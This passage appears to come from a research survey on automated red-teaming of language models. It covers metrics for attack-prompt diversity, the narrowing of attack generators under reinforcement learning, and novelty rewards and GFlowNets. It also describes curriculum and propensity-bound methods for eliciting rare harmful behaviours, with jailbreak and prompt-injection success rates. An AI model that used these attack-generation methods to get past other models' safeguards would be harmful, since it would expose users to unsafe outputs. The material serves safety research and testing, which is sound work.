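Diversity within one behaviour and diversity across behaviours are very different quantities. In Song and colleagues' data, prompts with the same strategy but different behaviours had an average similarity of 0.347. A generator that used one strategy for eight behaviours would have a mean distance of 0.65 and a Vendi score of 6.0, nearly twice the values in the table for the generator with four strategies. Most of that score would come from the tester's list of behaviours.

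One solution is to measure each behaviour separately and average the results, as Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) do with cosine similarity in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. But this does not detect a generator that reuses the same four templates for every behaviour. To detect that, the tester has to compare prompts across behaviours after removing what each prompt asks for. Damianakis and Psounis replace the goal, and the names and other details in it, with placeholders before they embed a prompt. Song and colleagues alter the embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover the behaviour from them. Beutel and colleagues used a similar correction earlier.

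A diversity score also depends on whether the set contains every output or only the successes. Suppose a generator writes prompts using ten strategies, and only one works. The effective number of strategies may be as high as ten for its outputs, but it is one for its successes. The first figure describes how widely the generator searched, and the second describes what a developer can learn from the results. *X-Teaming* (2025) measures diversity at two stages, first among ten attack plans for each behaviour and then among three successful prompts. Diverse plans don't guarantee diverse successes, since plans with different personas may lead to similar prompts or fail.

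Varied prompts may all expose the same weakness. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore groups a target's failures into clusters and counts the clusters. Targets with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864), which is the paper's evidence that the count reflects real variety. But a clustering algorithm may also find more clusters just because it has more errors to group. Comparing the same number of errors from each target would be more convincing.

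*Auto-RT* (2025) tests more directly whether prompts work in different ways, without using labels. The researchers defend the target against the strategies from a first round of attacks, attack it again, and measure the remaining success rate. A generator that can elicit "over the lazy dog" only by asking for repetition should then fail, while one that also uses the sentence about the fox should still succeed. However, if the defence blocks only particular wordings, mere rewordings would look like new strategies.

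### Scores that change for the wrong reasons

Attackers can raise embedding distance without finding a new strategy. Damianakis and Psounis cite an earlier study in which attackers inflated diversity scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant openings. Damianakis and Psounis also found that the choice of encoder can change how methods rank. They compared 98 successful attacks per method. With one encoder, their own system and a rival called PIMiner had the same Vendi score, 9.7. With another, PIMiner scored 13.9 and their system scored at most 11.8.

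Optimising for a measure makes it less informative. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) report a self-BLEU of 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the best of four other methods. Their training reward includes 1 − self-BLEU, and they also use self-BLEU and distinct-2 to choose settings. The low score is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked, but weaker evidence that the prompts use more strategies. The reward also includes embedding distance, which the main comparison with other methods leaves out.

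Longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Tava sorted pairs of prompts from an untrained generator by length and found an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26 in the shortest third and 0.20 to 0.21 in the longest. Measured diversity can therefore fall just because training makes prompts longer. Attack Diversity Retention is the trained generator's within-behaviour distance divided by the untrained generator's. To account for length, Tava added a version that compares pairs of similar length and weights each length band by its share of the untrained generator's pairs.

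Length affects vocabulary measures even more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares measures on news articles and summaries. Scores based on the ratio of unique words to all words were highly correlated with length, but Self-BLEU was not. The paper advises against comparing scores for texts of different lengths and recommends always reporting the length.

Sample size matters because coverage can only rise as a tester adds successes. A fair comparison uses the same number from each method. If a method has M successes, of which m_s use strategy s, a random selection of n of them will cover on average

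Σ_s [1 − C(M − m_s, n) / C(M, n)]

strategies. This is the formula for a smaller attack budget, applied to each strategy in turn. In the table, the generators with counts of (5, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both cover four strategies, but random halves of their prompts cover 2.5 and 3.1.

Unlike mean distance, the Vendi score tends to grow with sample size, since its maximum is the number of prompts in the sample. Hu and colleagues count topics among 1,000 successful prompts, or among all successes if there are fewer, so a method that rarely succeeds can have a lower topic count just because its sample is smaller.

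### Errors in labels and choices in lists

Label-based measures avoid many of these problems but depend on the classifier. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful prompt three times. The labels from two runs overlapped by 84% on average when the model chose from a list of 132 narrow strategies, and by 96% when it chose from six broad classes. For most of their results, they kept a label if at least two of the three runs agreed on it.

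Coverage gives a strategy with one success the same weight as a strategy with hundreds, so even rare classification errors can distort it. Suppose all 500 of a generator's successes use the same strategy, and the classifier mislabels 1% of them at random as one of twenty others. Coverage then rises from one strategy to five or six. The effective number of strategies rises only to about 1.07, so it is a useful check on a surprisingly high coverage figure.

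The number of labels per prompt also matters. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* classifies each prompt under one main strategy, while Damianakis and Psounis allow several. Prompts from their taxonomy sweep had about two labels each, and those from rival methods had five or six. When there are few successes, allowing several labels favours methods that combine many strategies in a single prompt.

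Independent labels are also better than labels from the encoder used to measure distance. Tava gives each prompt the label whose description is nearest in embedding space, and acknowledges that the labels are therefore not independent evidence about strategy.

Coverage figures from different lists are not comparable, because whoever writes a list decides how hard it is to cover fully. AutoPI's successes covered all six of its broad classes but only 78 of the 132 narrow strategies. Splitting one entry into ten lowers the coverage of a method that has used only one of the ten, although its prompts haven't changed. Merging two strategies also reduces the effective number.

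### Strategies that nobody found

All these measures use only the prompts that a tester has found. Suppose four strategies can get past one target and four hundred can get past another, but a generator finds the same eight prompts for both. Every measure then has the same value for the two targets. Estimating what the tester missed requires an assumption about how the prompts were collected.

Ecologists face this problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the number of rarely seen species to estimate the unseen part of an animal population. Efron and Thisted applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words absent from his known works.

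If strategies take the place of species, the quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next successful prompt will use a strategy not yet seen. Let f₁ be the number of strategies that occur exactly once among n successes. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n.

This is because, if we set aside one success at random, the chance that no other success uses its strategy is f₁/n. When none does, the strategy would have been new to someone who had seen only the other successes.

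Suppose a generator has 200 successes in 30 strategies. Twelve strategies occur once, six occur twice, four occur three times and the other eight occur much more often. The estimated missing mass is 12/200, or 6%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) also discusses estimators for the number of unseen species. A common form of the Chao estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number seen, where f₂ is the number of strategies that occur twice. This gives 144/12, or 12 more strategies, for a total of about 42. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new strategies will appear if the tester collects another tn successes:

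t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For another 100 successes, t is 0.5 and the estimate is 6 − 1.5 + 0.5, or about five new strategies. The formula becomes unstable when t is above 1, because the powers of t grow, so it is unreliable for predicting the result of a much larger run. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) presents a more stable estimator. In one test, it accurately estimated the number of distinct words in a dataset from 20% of the words.

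These methods estimate what the same generator would find if it wrote more prompts. They do not estimate how many strategies would work on the target. If a generator always asks the target to repeat "over the lazy dog", f₁ and the estimated missing mass are both 0, but the prompt about the fox still works. A low estimate is a reason to stop sampling from this generator and try another method, but it doesn't show that the target is safe.

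The estimates also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Repeated samples from a finished generator meet this condition, but a search that learns from its results does not. A search that avoids strategies it has already found will find more strategies only once, which raises the estimate. A filter that deletes similar prompts can have the same effect. Classification errors can also raise the estimate, because most of the false strategies in the example with 500 successes would occur exactly once.

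Comparing two generators may help account for strategies that one of them cannot produce. If one finds 20 strategies and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the simplest capture–recapture estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. This assumes that each generator is no more likely to find the strategies the other found than those the other missed. Generators trained on similar text probably find many of the same strategies, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

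Software engineers have used unseen-species methods to estimate undiscovered defects. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites work on testing as species discovery and on capture–recapture in software inspections. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies unseen-species methods to language models' knowledge. No published red-teaming study appears to use these methods to estimate undiscovered strategies.

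Papers usually give only a final count, which is not enough for these calculations. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) makes this point about lists of language-model errors and calls for measuring how the number of known error types grows with sample size. Red-teaming researchers could plot such a curve from data they already have, using the formula above for smaller samples. If the curve is still rising steeply at the full sample size, more sampling would probably find more strategies.

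### What a paper should report

The most useful result to publish is a table with the number of successful prompts for each combination of behaviour and strategy. Readers could use it to calculate coverage, effective numbers, the expected coverage of smaller samples and the estimated missing mass. Researchers should also explain how they counted prompts with several labels. The table contains no working prompts, so they could release it even when they keep the prompts private, as Tava does.

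A paper should also report how the researchers collected the successes, including the number of attempts, whether the method learned from earlier results, any filter for similar prompts, and whether the search stopped after its first success. AutoPI stops after its first success, so the order in which it tries strategies affects which ones are credited.

A paper that uses strategy labels should publish the full list and test the classifier against people's judgements on a sample of prompts. Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting results for each class of strategy alongside the success rate, so that readers can see which strategies a claim of robustness is based on.

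An embedding measure is a useful addition because it can detect differences that the list omits. The paper should calculate it within each behaviour, on equal numbers of successes, and report the encoder and the prompt lengths. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) similarly compares systems' Vendi scores only under the same encoder and averages over contexts afterwards. A second encoder would show whether the ranking depends on the first. Self-BLEU takes little compute and detects near-copies well, but it shouldn't be the only evidence of diversity. If a measure was part of the training reward or was used to choose the settings, the paper should also report one that was used for neither.

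## Does training narrow what a generator produces?

Reinforcement learning can make a generator repeat itself, which researchers call mode collapse. Once one kind of prompt earns rewards, training makes it more probable, so the generator produces other kinds less often and has fewer chances to learn from them.

In the earlier example, a request to repeat "over the lazy dog" works 90% of the time, and the start of the sentence about the fox works 50% of the time. In a simplified version of training, the generator begins by using each strategy equally often. Each update multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(2 × success rate), then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

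| Updates | Request to repeat | Start of the sentence | Average success | Chance that 16 prompts all ask for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 78% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 83% | 5% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 87% | 25% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 89% | 75% |

The last two updates raise the average success rate only from 87% to 89%, but they cut the share of the second strategy from 8% to 2%. At 2%, most batches of 16 prompts don't include that strategy, so training on them gives no information about how well it works.

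Training can narrow what a generator produces even when two strategies work equally well. In a small batch, one will often succeed more by luck, and training then makes it more probable. Luck in later batches can reverse this while both are common, but once a strategy is rare, the generator hardly ever writes it, so training rarely reinforces it.

Another problem with the usual objective is that neither its reward for success nor its KL penalty favors new prompts, as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. In their experiments, a larger KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less successful.

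### The trade-off in 2022

An early study, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), found this tension between success and variety. The researchers looked for questions that would make a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters reply offensively. They began with zero-shot generation, in which a language model with no training for the task continued a list of questions to ask someone. Only 3.7% of the 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply, but that gave them more than 18,000 successes.

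They used these results to improve the generator in three ways. For few-shot generation, they put five of the questions into the model's prompt as examples. They chose each with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r was the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question that scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one that scored 0.1. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned the model on the successful questions. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, minimising

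α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss.

Few-shot generation raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. Supervised learning had a similar success rate but produced less variety. Reinforcement learning was the most successful, with over 40% offensive replies at α = 0.3, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Raising the penalty to α = 0.4 made the questions more varied but less successful, about level on both measures with those that paid human testers had written.

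### Diversity over 24 updates

Tava tracked this narrowing during training, trying to reproduce a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026. In each of three runs, a generator with 14 billion parameters learned to attack a smaller target model while the target learned to refuse. Each round updated the generator twice and the target once. For each of its updates, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 behaviours. It received a reward of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, and GRPO used these rewards to update it. Its instructions stated the behaviour but suggested no strategies.

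After every update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 behaviours outside the training set, from which Tava calculated its Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). An ADR of 0.75 means that the embedding distance between prompts for the same behaviour has fallen by a quarter from its original value. Tava decided before training to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for its ADR was below 0.75 while the generator remained effective. The table gives the ADR at each planned check and, in brackets, the ASR@1 against the original version of the target. Before training, ASR@1 was 4% in the first run and zero in the others.

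| Generator updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
| 16 | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| 24 | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

All three runs met the criterion only at the final check. By then, at least one of eight prompts succeeded for every behaviour, up from 15% to 23% of behaviours before training. The narrowing would therefore not have hurt a tester who needed only one success per behaviour.

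Diversity did not fall steadily. In run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second. This may be because training moved the generator from mostly using one strategy to mostly using another. If the generator in the two-strategy example had initially produced the fox prompt 95% of the time, its output would have become more varied until both strategies were equally common, and then less varied. Someone who measured diversity only after the first few updates might conclude that training broadens what a generator produces.

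Tava's strategy labels fit this explanation. Before training, 65% of the 20 successful prompts asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and none presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. The share asking for another format fell to 53% over the first three updates and 16% over the last three, while the share using fiction or a hypothetical rose to 14% and then 63%. The effective number of strategies fell from 3.8 to 3.0 between these two periods, but an equal mixture of early and late successes would have 4.0. A tester can therefore recover some variety by keeping successful prompts from the whole of training instead of relying on the finished generator.

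The runs also differed greatly in their mix of strategies, despite their similar ADRs. After the last update, one strategy accounted for 79% of successes in run 1, and the effective number of strategies was about two. Run 3 still had an effective number of about four, and its most common strategies accounted for 32%, 30%, 19% and 17% of successes. Embedding distance fell by nearly the same amount in both runs, so most of the loss in run 3 probably came from more uniform wording within each strategy.

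Some of the fall in ADR came from the generator's longer prompts. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the final ADR values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three confidence intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75. These results still support a loss of diversity, though perhaps a smaller one than the main figures suggest.

Tava stopped training after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22, which could also exaggerate the loss. ADR fluctuates from one update to the next, and in run 1 it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so the fall might have looked smaller if training had continued. The final checks used newly sampled prompts, but from the same generators and for the same 26 behaviours. Tava did not score the 208 behaviours reserved for testing or do a comparison run with the target kept fixed. The experiment is good evidence that a successful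 generator's output can narrow, but it can't show how much of the narrowing came from training both models together.

### Paying for novelty

A direct remedy is to reward prompts for being new. Hong and colleagues call this curiosity-driven red-teaming. They keep every prompt x that the generator has written during training and maximise the average of

R(y) − β × KL penalty − λ₀ log q(x) + λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x),

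where R(y) is the judge's score for the response and q(x) is the probability that the generator gives the prompt. The third term is an entropy bonus. B₁ is minus the self-BLEU of the new prompt against the earlier ones, and B₂ is minus the sum of its embedding similarities to them. If the generator has written hundreds of requests for repetition, another one gets a much larger penalty than the first prompt about the fox.

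In experiments on models with little or no safety training, Hong and colleagues' method produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar or higher success. The entropy bonus alone achieved little. But they evaluated all the prompts generated during training, so their results are weaker evidence of how varied the finished generator's prompts were.

The method also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 7B Chat gave responses that the judge classified as toxic. In one published example, the target was asked about playing college football and replied that it was not a real or safe activity. The judge put the probability of toxicity at 51%. In another, it gave 85% to a confused reply about what children can do for their parents. At least some of these prompts seem to have exposed errors in the judge rather than harmful behaviour by the target.

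Later comparisons found that novelty rewards can greatly reduce a generator's success rate. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used them to train a generator against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training, and the generator found no successful prompts. A likely reason is that success was so rare that novelty supplied nearly all the reward, and it is easy to write something new that doesn't work. Hong and colleagues warn that testers must tune the reward weights to keep novelty from dominating.

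Training with these rewards is also unreliable. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, ran the method three times against each of four small models. Its average success rate on Gemma-3-4b-it was 67%, but the reported variation between runs implies that almost every prompt succeeded in two runs and almost none in the third.

These failures may be due more to the particular implementation than to the idea. In Lee and Lee's comparison, Hong and colleagues' method had an average toxicity score of 0.16 and a self-BLEU of 0.47. CALM, a later method that rewards curiosity token by token, scored 0.61 and 0.23, so it was both more effective and more varied in wording.

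### Sampling in proportion to reward

Instead of adding a bonus for novelty, Lee and colleagues use a GFlowNet (generative flow network), which samples prompts in proportion to the reward

R(x) = exp((1/β) × E[log c(x, y)]) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where c(x, y) is the judge's probability that the response is harmful, the average runs over the target's responses, and p_ref(x) is the probability of the prompt under the model before training. The parameters β and γ control the weight of harmfulness and fluency. Because the formula averages logarithms, it strongly favours reliable prompts. If c is 0.99 for half of the responses and 0.01 for the other half, the first factor is only about 0.1 at β = 1.

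Training minimises the squared error

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²,

which is zero when q(x) = R(x)/Z. Here the algorithm has to estimate Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two strategies have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 at β = 1 and are equally fluent, the ideal generator uses them 64% and 36% of the time. At β = 0.1, the shares are 99.7% and 0.3%, so sampling in proportion to reward does not by itself guarantee variety.

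The ideal distribution has the same form as the one for training with a KL penalty, but a GFlowNet helps because it can also learn from stored prompts that the current generator rarely writes. After five updates in the first table, the fox prompt has a probability of 2%. Its squared error from the 64–36 split is 8.9, versus 0.2 for the repetition request. If the fox prompt is still in storage, training on it will raise its probability again.

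GFlowNet training alone was not effective against models with safety training. On Gemma-2b-it, 12% of its prompts succeeded, compared with 98% for REINFORCE. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they collected the first-stage prompts that were both effective and fluent and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate to 85%, still below that of REINFORCE. But the REINFORCE prompts were almost identical to one another, and none of them worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, while 27% of the prompts from the two-stage method did.

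The second stage works only if the first has found enough good prompts. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, GFlowNet training collected 9,021 prompts for imitation, while training with novelty rewards collected none.

GFlowNets can themselves collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* attributes this partly to noisy rewards and partly to errors in estimating Z. It compares prompts in pairs, because Z cancels out in the condition

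log q(x₁) − log q(x₂) = log R(x₁) − log R(x₂).

The method also masks unreliable rewards and discourages gibberish. These changes make training more stable without changing the target distribution, so a small β would still favour the most effective prompts.

### Rewarding difference from earlier attempts

Beutel and colleagues divide the problem in two. A language model first writes a large number of goals, each with its own success criterion, and a generator then learns to write prompts for them. Different goals already require somewhat different prompts. To vary the prompts for a single goal, the generator makes several attempts in a row and sees the earlier ones each time. The reward is

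R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length.

R_example applies only to the first attempt and keeps the prompt close to an example supplied with the goal. From the second attempt on, R_difference is 1 minus the prompt's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. In one version, the researchers remove the directions associated with the goals from the embeddings so that the comparison focuses on style. R_length discourages long prompts, because adding irrelevant text is an easy way to make a prompt look different from earlier ones.

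With this design, the generator does not need to choose strategies at random. It can always ask for repetition first and then, given that attempt as input, always use the sentence about the fox. Beutel and colleagues ran their generators at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and the multi-attempt versions still produced more variety as the attempts went on.

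The table shows their results for eliciting unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure is an average over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained generators, three training runs.

| Generator | Success | Embedding distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
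| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with style comparison | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeds 17 percentage points less often than training on success alone, but it produces far more variety. It also does better than novelty rewards on all three measures, although success rates varied a lot between runs.

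The success rates come from a general moderation model and don't show whether the generator achieved the goal it was given. When judged by the criteria for each goal, the generator trained on single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and both versions trained with several attempts succeeded 3% of the time. Half of the success reward came from the moderation model, and the generators mostly learned to satisfy that model and ignore the goals. They therefore lost much of the variety that the goals should have supplied.

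This problem did not arise in a second experiment on prompt injection, where the goal's criterion was the only reward for success. Most goals were harmless, such as making the target include a particular phrase in its answer. The three trained versions succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained generator, while the embedding distance fell only from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21. Training caused little narrowing by this measure, but the measure compares prompts for different goals, so much of the remaining distance could come from differences between the goals.

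### Fixing the target along the way

Yun and colleagues leave the reward formula alone and change the target. They train a GFlowNet generator for a while, collect its successful prompts, and fine-tune the target to refuse them. They then reset the generator to its original state, clear its stored prompts and start again with the updated target. After five rounds, they train a final generator to imitate the successful prompts from all of them. In round k, the reward is

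R_k(x) = p_ref(x) × exp((1/β) × E[c(x, y)]),

where the average runs over responses from that round's target. If fine-tuning reduced the success of requests for repetition from 90% to 5%, the prompt about the fox would become ten times as effective as they are. A fresh generator would then have a strong reason to use it.

To test whether this finds more, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet and another on prompts from their method, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Their prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time and the GFlowNet's 0.07%, which shows that the new method covered nearly everything the GFlowNet found, but not the reverse. The 2026 conference version of *Active Attacks* reports the ratio of these rates as a gain of more than 400 times. The ratio compares attacks on two different models, so it doesn't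 mean that the prompts became 400 times as effective.

Against the four original targets, an average of 89% of the final generator's prompts succeeded, a moderate drop from the ordinary GFlowNet's 97%. Since most prompts still worked on the original models, the weaknesses found in the later rounds cannot have come mainly from the fine-tuning.

Tava's generators also faced a changing target, yet they narrowed. The difference may be that Tava kept training the same generator, while Yun and colleagues reset theirs and combined the results of all the rounds. Tava's updates to the target were also small, with at most 64 successful prompts each, so the target may not have changed enough to stop the favourite strategy from working. Training against a fixed target also seems risky, since GPT-Red collapsed when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

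### When success and variety rise together

Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) trained several general-purpose generators and found that the more successful ones also wrote more diverse successful prompts, which appears to contradict the trade-off between success and diversity. Untrained sampling was still slightly more diverse than the best of the trained generators.

These findings are compatible with generators losing variety during training. A finished generator with better training settings can score higher than the others on both measures, even if all of them lost some variety. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance may also explain part of the pattern.

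Their generators also received much more help than Tava's. The researchers asked a language model for 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request for every goal. Each input to the generator combined the goal with one example and one disguise. A generator that followed these suggestions would write different prompts for different inputs, even if its writing was otherwise repetitive. The successful prompts often used the suggestions, so training had less opportunity to remove variety than in Tava's experiment, where the generator had to choose the strategy itself.

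Adding a reward for diversity had mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues penalised similarity to a fixed set of prompts from the untrained model. With one choice of settings, the successful prompts were more diverse than those sampled from the untrained model, though success on the training goals fell slightly. But training collapsed and the generator rarely succeeded with the settings that had worked best without the diversity reward.

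### New strategies or new wording

A reward for difference can favour rewording over a new strategy. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity was 0.717 with a shared strategy and 0.649 without one. Suppose the reward is the success rate multiplied by 1 minus similarity, and the generator has just used a strategy that works 90% of the time. Rewording that strategy gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.283, or about 0.25. Switching to a strategy that works half the time gives 0.5 × 0.351, or about 0.18. Switching gives the higher reward only if the new strategy works at least 73% of the time. Removing the goal from the embeddings, as Beutel and colleagues do, should give differences in strategy more weight.

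The published prompts suggest that novelty rewards mostly produce new wording. Beutel and colleagues say the prompts from their version of this method look fairly uniform to the human eye, despite higher diversity scores. In Yun and colleagues' examples, a generator trained with novelty rewards kept producing slightly different questions about weaknesses in computer networks.

GFlowNets seem to produce some additional attack styles as well as new wording, but their prompts can still be mostly about one subject. They filled more of Wang and colleagues' grid of risk categories and attack styles than REINFORCE did. However, nearly all of Yun and colleagues' examples from an ordinary GFlowNet ask how to find out where someone is or lives.

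Rewarding difference from earlier attempts has better support as a way to find new strategies. The generator's text changed substantially between attempts with this training, especially when the reward compared style, whereas without it the generator made nearly the same attempt each time and stayed close to the example. This is a judgement from a few samples, and a change of style can still leave the strategy the same.

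Changing the target should in principle be the most effective of these remedies, because it can stop every version of an old strategy from earning reward. This works only if the target learns to refuse more than the wordings it has seen.

Yun and colleagues' main evidence of breadth is the range of subjects their prompts cover. Their examples span six of the judge's 11 hazard categories, while those from each of the other trained generators fall into a single category. The example for one of the six, specialised advice, is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the target answered with standard medical information. The others are mostly direct questions on different harmful subjects. The method clearly moved the generator to new subjects, but there is much less evidence that it found new ways of getting past the target's defences.

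## Can generators reach rare behaviours and behaviours they were not trained on?

Training narrows the range of prompts a generator writes because it favours the ones that succeed. When the target behaviour is rare, there may be no successes to favour, and GRPO provides no training signal from a group in which every prompt fails. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

Suppose a generator writes 64 prompts per update for one behaviour, and one prompt in 10,000 succeeds before training. More than 99% of updates then contain no success, and a run of 400 updates has only two or three that do. If one prompt in a million succeeds, the whole run has a 2.5% chance of producing any success. A lone success among 64 prompts also gets a relative reward of +7.9, compared with about −0.1 for each failure, so training strongly reinforces everything in that prompt, including the parts that didn't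 contribute to its success.

Li and colleagues largely avoid the problem when the behaviour is an exact string, because they can use the string's probability to tell which prompts are closer to producing it. When the behaviour is defined by a written criterion, the judge can only score the responses it receives.

### A bound that uses another model's responses

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Chowdhury, Schwettmann and colleagues at Transluce have a second model, the proposal, write the responses that a judge scores. The proposal shows the behaviour more often than the target does. They then correct each score for how probable the same response would have been from the target.

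For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target responds with y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let S(y) be the judge's score, where 0 is a perfect response and worse responses have negative scores. The aim is to raise

log E_p[exp S],

where E_p is an average over the target's responses. If every failure scored minus infinity, this would be the log of the elicitation probability. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) turns the average into one over the proposal's responses:

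E_p[exp S] = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · exp S(y) = E_q[exp(S + log p − log q)].

By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Therefore

log E_p[exp S] ≥ E_q[S + log p − log q].

The right-hand side is the propensity bound, or PRBO. Suppose the target has only two possible responses. One shows the behaviour, with S = 0 and p = 0.001, and the other doesn't, with S = −10 and p = 0.999. The true value is log(0.001 + 0.999 × e^(−10)), or about −6.86. If the proposal gives each response half the time, the bound is

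0.5 × [0 + log(0.001/0.5)] + 0.5 × [−10 + log(0.999/0.5)] ≈ −7.76.

| How often the proposal shows the behaviour | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the same as the target) | −9.99 |
| 50% | −7.76 |
| 95.7% | −6.86 |
| 99.9% | −6.90 |

The propensity bound equals the true value when the proposal q is proportional to p × exp S. Here, that q shows the behaviour 95.7% of the time. If q always writes the same perfect response y, the bound becomes log p(y), which is the reward for string elicitation. The propensity bound therefore extends that reward to behaviours that can be worded in many ways.

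Its main benefit is making small improvements detectable. If a better prompt doubles p to 0.002, the bound with q = 0.5 rises from −7.76 to −7.42, whereas a tester who sampled 64 responses from the target would probably see no success with either prompt.

The bound also gives a minimum for how often the target shows the behaviour. In the example, a value of −7.76 implies a rate of at least 0.04%, while the true rate is 0.1%. In practice the tester has to estimate the bound from samples, so the minimum is uncertain.

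### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

Transluce used the bound to train generators against open models including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the generators found behaviours nobody had known about, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. Schwettmann's talk about this work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Qwen recommending self-injury in response to a prompt from a simulated user in distress.

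Such cases show that the behaviour exists and that a realistic message can elicit it. Measuring how much the bound contributed would require a comparison with other methods. Schwettmann also points out that the technique finds situations that might elicit a behaviour but does not estimate how likely those situations are in real use.

Search can find unusual behaviours too. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce project, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six newer open models. One of its two methods uses white-box access to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. In one harmless example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma.

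They then sampled many more responses for each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them, so a behaviour that is rare in ordinary use can be common once a user sends the right kind of prompt. Even a low rate matters because evaluations may cover only thousands of examples, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes.

### Starting with an easier target

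A tester can also change the target instead of the reward. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) train a generator against a series of modified versions of the target, and finally against the original. The behaviour is harder to elicit from each version than from the one before. The generator moves to the next version when the average judge score of its latest group of prompts reaches 60 out of 100.

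Suppose there are five steps, and each makes a given prompt ten times less likely to succeed. A generator that succeeds 80% of the time on one version will succeed 8% of the time on the next, which gives about five successes in a group of 64, enough to learn from. If it went straight from the easiest version to the original, only eight prompts in a million would succeed.

Burzyński and colleagues varied the settings for one behaviour, running each setting three times, and found that the size of the steps mattered. With two large steps, all three runs reached the original target and then failed there. Five steps and ten steps both worked consistently. When generators could advance at a score of 20, one run failed, presumably because they advanced before they had learnt enough. Thresholds from 40 to 90 all worked.

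A strong KL penalty made two of three runs fail before they reached the original target. Without the penalty, scores were good, but entropy fell to nearly zero in two of three runs. A curriculum therefore helps a generator find a successful prompt but does not keep its prompts varied afterwards.

### One behaviour at a time

The main experiments used a generator with nine billion parameters and two open targets, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. The behaviours were detailed instructions for dangerous activities, which the targets should refuse to give. For each target, Burzyński and colleagues chose four behaviours that a generator not yet trained with reinforcement learning had never fully elicited in about 5,100 attempts. The easiest version of the target readily gave such instructions, so the target was capable of producing them.

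They trained a separate generator three times for each behaviour and tested it on the original target. The table gives the average ASR@1 over the four behaviours.

| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, without reasoning | 0% | 2% | 16% |
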